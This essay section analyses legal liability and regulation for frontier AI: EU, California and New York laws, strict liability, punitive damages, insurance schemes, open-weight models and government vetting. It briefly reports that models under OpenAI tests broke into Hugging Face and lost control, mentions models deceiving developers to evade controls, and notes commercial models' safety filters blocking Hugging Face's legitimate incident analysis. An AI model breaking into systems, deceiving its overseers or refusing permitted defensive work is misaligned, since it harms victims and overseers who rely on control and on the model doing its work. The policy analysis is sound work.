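Some binding rules cover the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act is the widest in scope. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) was the first American law on frontier AI developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York followed with its RAISE Act.

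| Law | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
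| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The two American laws start at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times as many, and mainly require companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report incidents. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, a European fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2.1 billion, and only the European penalty would be large enough to matter to such a company.

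None of these laws fits the 2026 incidents well. SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California about either break-in. The EU's rules exclude models used only for research and prototyping before they go on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

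Australia also had no rule that covered the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was at their own discretion (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

The three laws also give victims no right to damages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate directive on defective products makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not.

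The American state laws may not last. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would require audits of the largest developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but would also stop states for three years from regulating how companies build models (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The audits would be an improvement on SB 53. Blocking state regulation before anyone knows whether the federal rules work is harder to defend, especially since those rules would also expire after three years.

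### Paying for the accident that has not happened

Ordinary damages do little to deter AI catastrophes, because incidents so far have cost little and the worst possible ones would cost more than any company could pay. Proposals for fixing this differ mainly in who pays and when.

The simplest approach is to apply strict liability to work on the most advanced AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts ask whether an activity stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care and whether it is uncommon. Few companies train frontier models, but nobody knows how safe reasonable care could make them. A developer can weaken the case for strict liability by arguing that its work is safe if done properly, but that argument invites the court to ask whether the developer did the work properly. Legislatures could avoid the uncertainty by imposing strict liability by statute.

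Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that strict liability is not enough and that courts should add punitive damages for uninsurable risk. These would apply when an AI system causes modest harm in an incident that could easily have been catastrophic, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion, but no court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. If courts instead added $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment would rise by that $1 billion (10% of $10 billion), and the payment would come due while the developer still existed.

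The Hugging Face attack is close to the case Weil has in mind, since the harm was small but involved the kind of loss of control that people fear on a larger scale. Weil's remedy needs a victim who sues, however, and Hugging Face's chief executive instead thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Somebody also has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages, and here they are a hundred times as large. Courts have sometimes considered the harm a defendant *could* have done, which gives Weil an argument, but a statute would be safer.

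A third plan borrows from nuclear law such as the Price–Anderson Act. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for critical AI incidents, up to a limit, and have to insure themselves. Suppose an agent disables hospital networks and does $20 billion of damage although everyone took reasonable care. Under negligence, victims would get nothing. Under strict liability, they would be owed everything but might have to pursue a bankrupt company. With exclusive liability capped at $15 billion, they would know whom to sue and insurance would pay $15 billion, but they or the government would bear the other $5 billion.

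Trout's plan has the best chance of getting victims paid, but it depends on insurers who can judge the danger. Reactors had engineering standards and a limited number of designs, whereas AI models change every few months. In 2025 some American insurers asked for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they don't yet trust their own estimates. Weil's plan gives developers a stronger incentive, if a court can work out the right sum.

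### Innovation, open models and users

Critics say liability will hold back a useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two of Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over the harm they cause (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). As Reason describes it, developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. The law already requires reasonable care of most people and businesses, so AI companies need a special reason to be exempt.

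The objection is stronger against strict liability. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits and do $2 billion of expected harm, but its developer would earn only $1 billion from it. The world would be better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it. A government could address this with a subsidy, or by limiting strict liability to the largest dangers. The objection also depends on the expected harm being smaller than the benefit, which people dispute for the most advanced models.

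Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use a model or withdraw it after release. If they had to pay for everything that strangers did with it, few would release one, and people investigating attacks would lose a useful tool. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines.

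A developer that releases a model's weights can't fix mistakes in the copies others download, so it has more reason to check the model beforehand. A fair rule would hold the developer liable for releasing a model with dangers it knew of or should have tested for, and hold people who modify the model liable for the dangers they add. The EU exempts many free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. The rules will be hard to enforce against developers abroad, including the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models.

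Users also deserve a share of the responsibility. A hospital that lets an agent run its whole network without supervision has taken a risk that the developer may know nothing about. If the developer alone were liable, the hospital would have less reason to be careful, which is the main drawback of exclusive liability. California's rule against blaming the AI applies to both users and developers, and lets courts compare their fault. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues still gave developers the highest ratings on nearly every risk. When a break-in happens during a company's own tests, no outside user shares the blame.

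### The government as gatekeeper

Governments are also the AI industry's customers and promoters. The US government buys models for its armed forces and has made winning the AI race official policy. Australia is designing a safety regulator while encouraging companies to train models there, partly to gain influence over them. AI investment has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and about half of it is linked to two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The state therefore has a financial reason not to press them too hard, although it has sued one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

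Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced which models reach the public. An executive order that month set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but an analysis on the legal website Lawfare concluded in October that this is a licensing system in practice.

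A check on models at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during an OpenAI test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with a model that was never going to be released. A government that wants to control this kind of danger has to look at what companies do with models before release.

If the government allows the release of a model that later causes a disaster, it has some responsibility. It had the power to stop the release and may have seen test results that nobody else outside the company had seen. Under international law, that knowledge could raise the standard of care other countries can expect from it. The developer would still be more to blame in most cases, because it built the model and knew more about it, just as the dam company still has to look after a dam that the ministry licensed.

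Getting damages from the government would be much harder. American law protects officials' policy judgements from negligence suits, and that protection defeated the claims of people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests. It doesn't cover officials who skip mandatory steps. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine sue the government, because they alleged that officials had licensed it without following such steps. A voluntary arrangement has few mandatory steps, so the less formal the vetting is, the fewer grounds there are for suing the government.

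Government approval can protect a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. In 2009 it allowed such a claim over an approved drug, largely because Congress had written the two laws differently. If an AI law followed the medical-device law, an injured person might be unable to sue either the developer, because the government had approved the AI model, or the government, because approval was a policy judgement.

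Congress could prevent this by listing the tests officials must run and stating that approval does not bar claims for damages. The Senate proposal, as Reuters described it in September, would let a company go to court if the government blocked its model. The reported terms included no way for the public to challenge a decision to allow a model.
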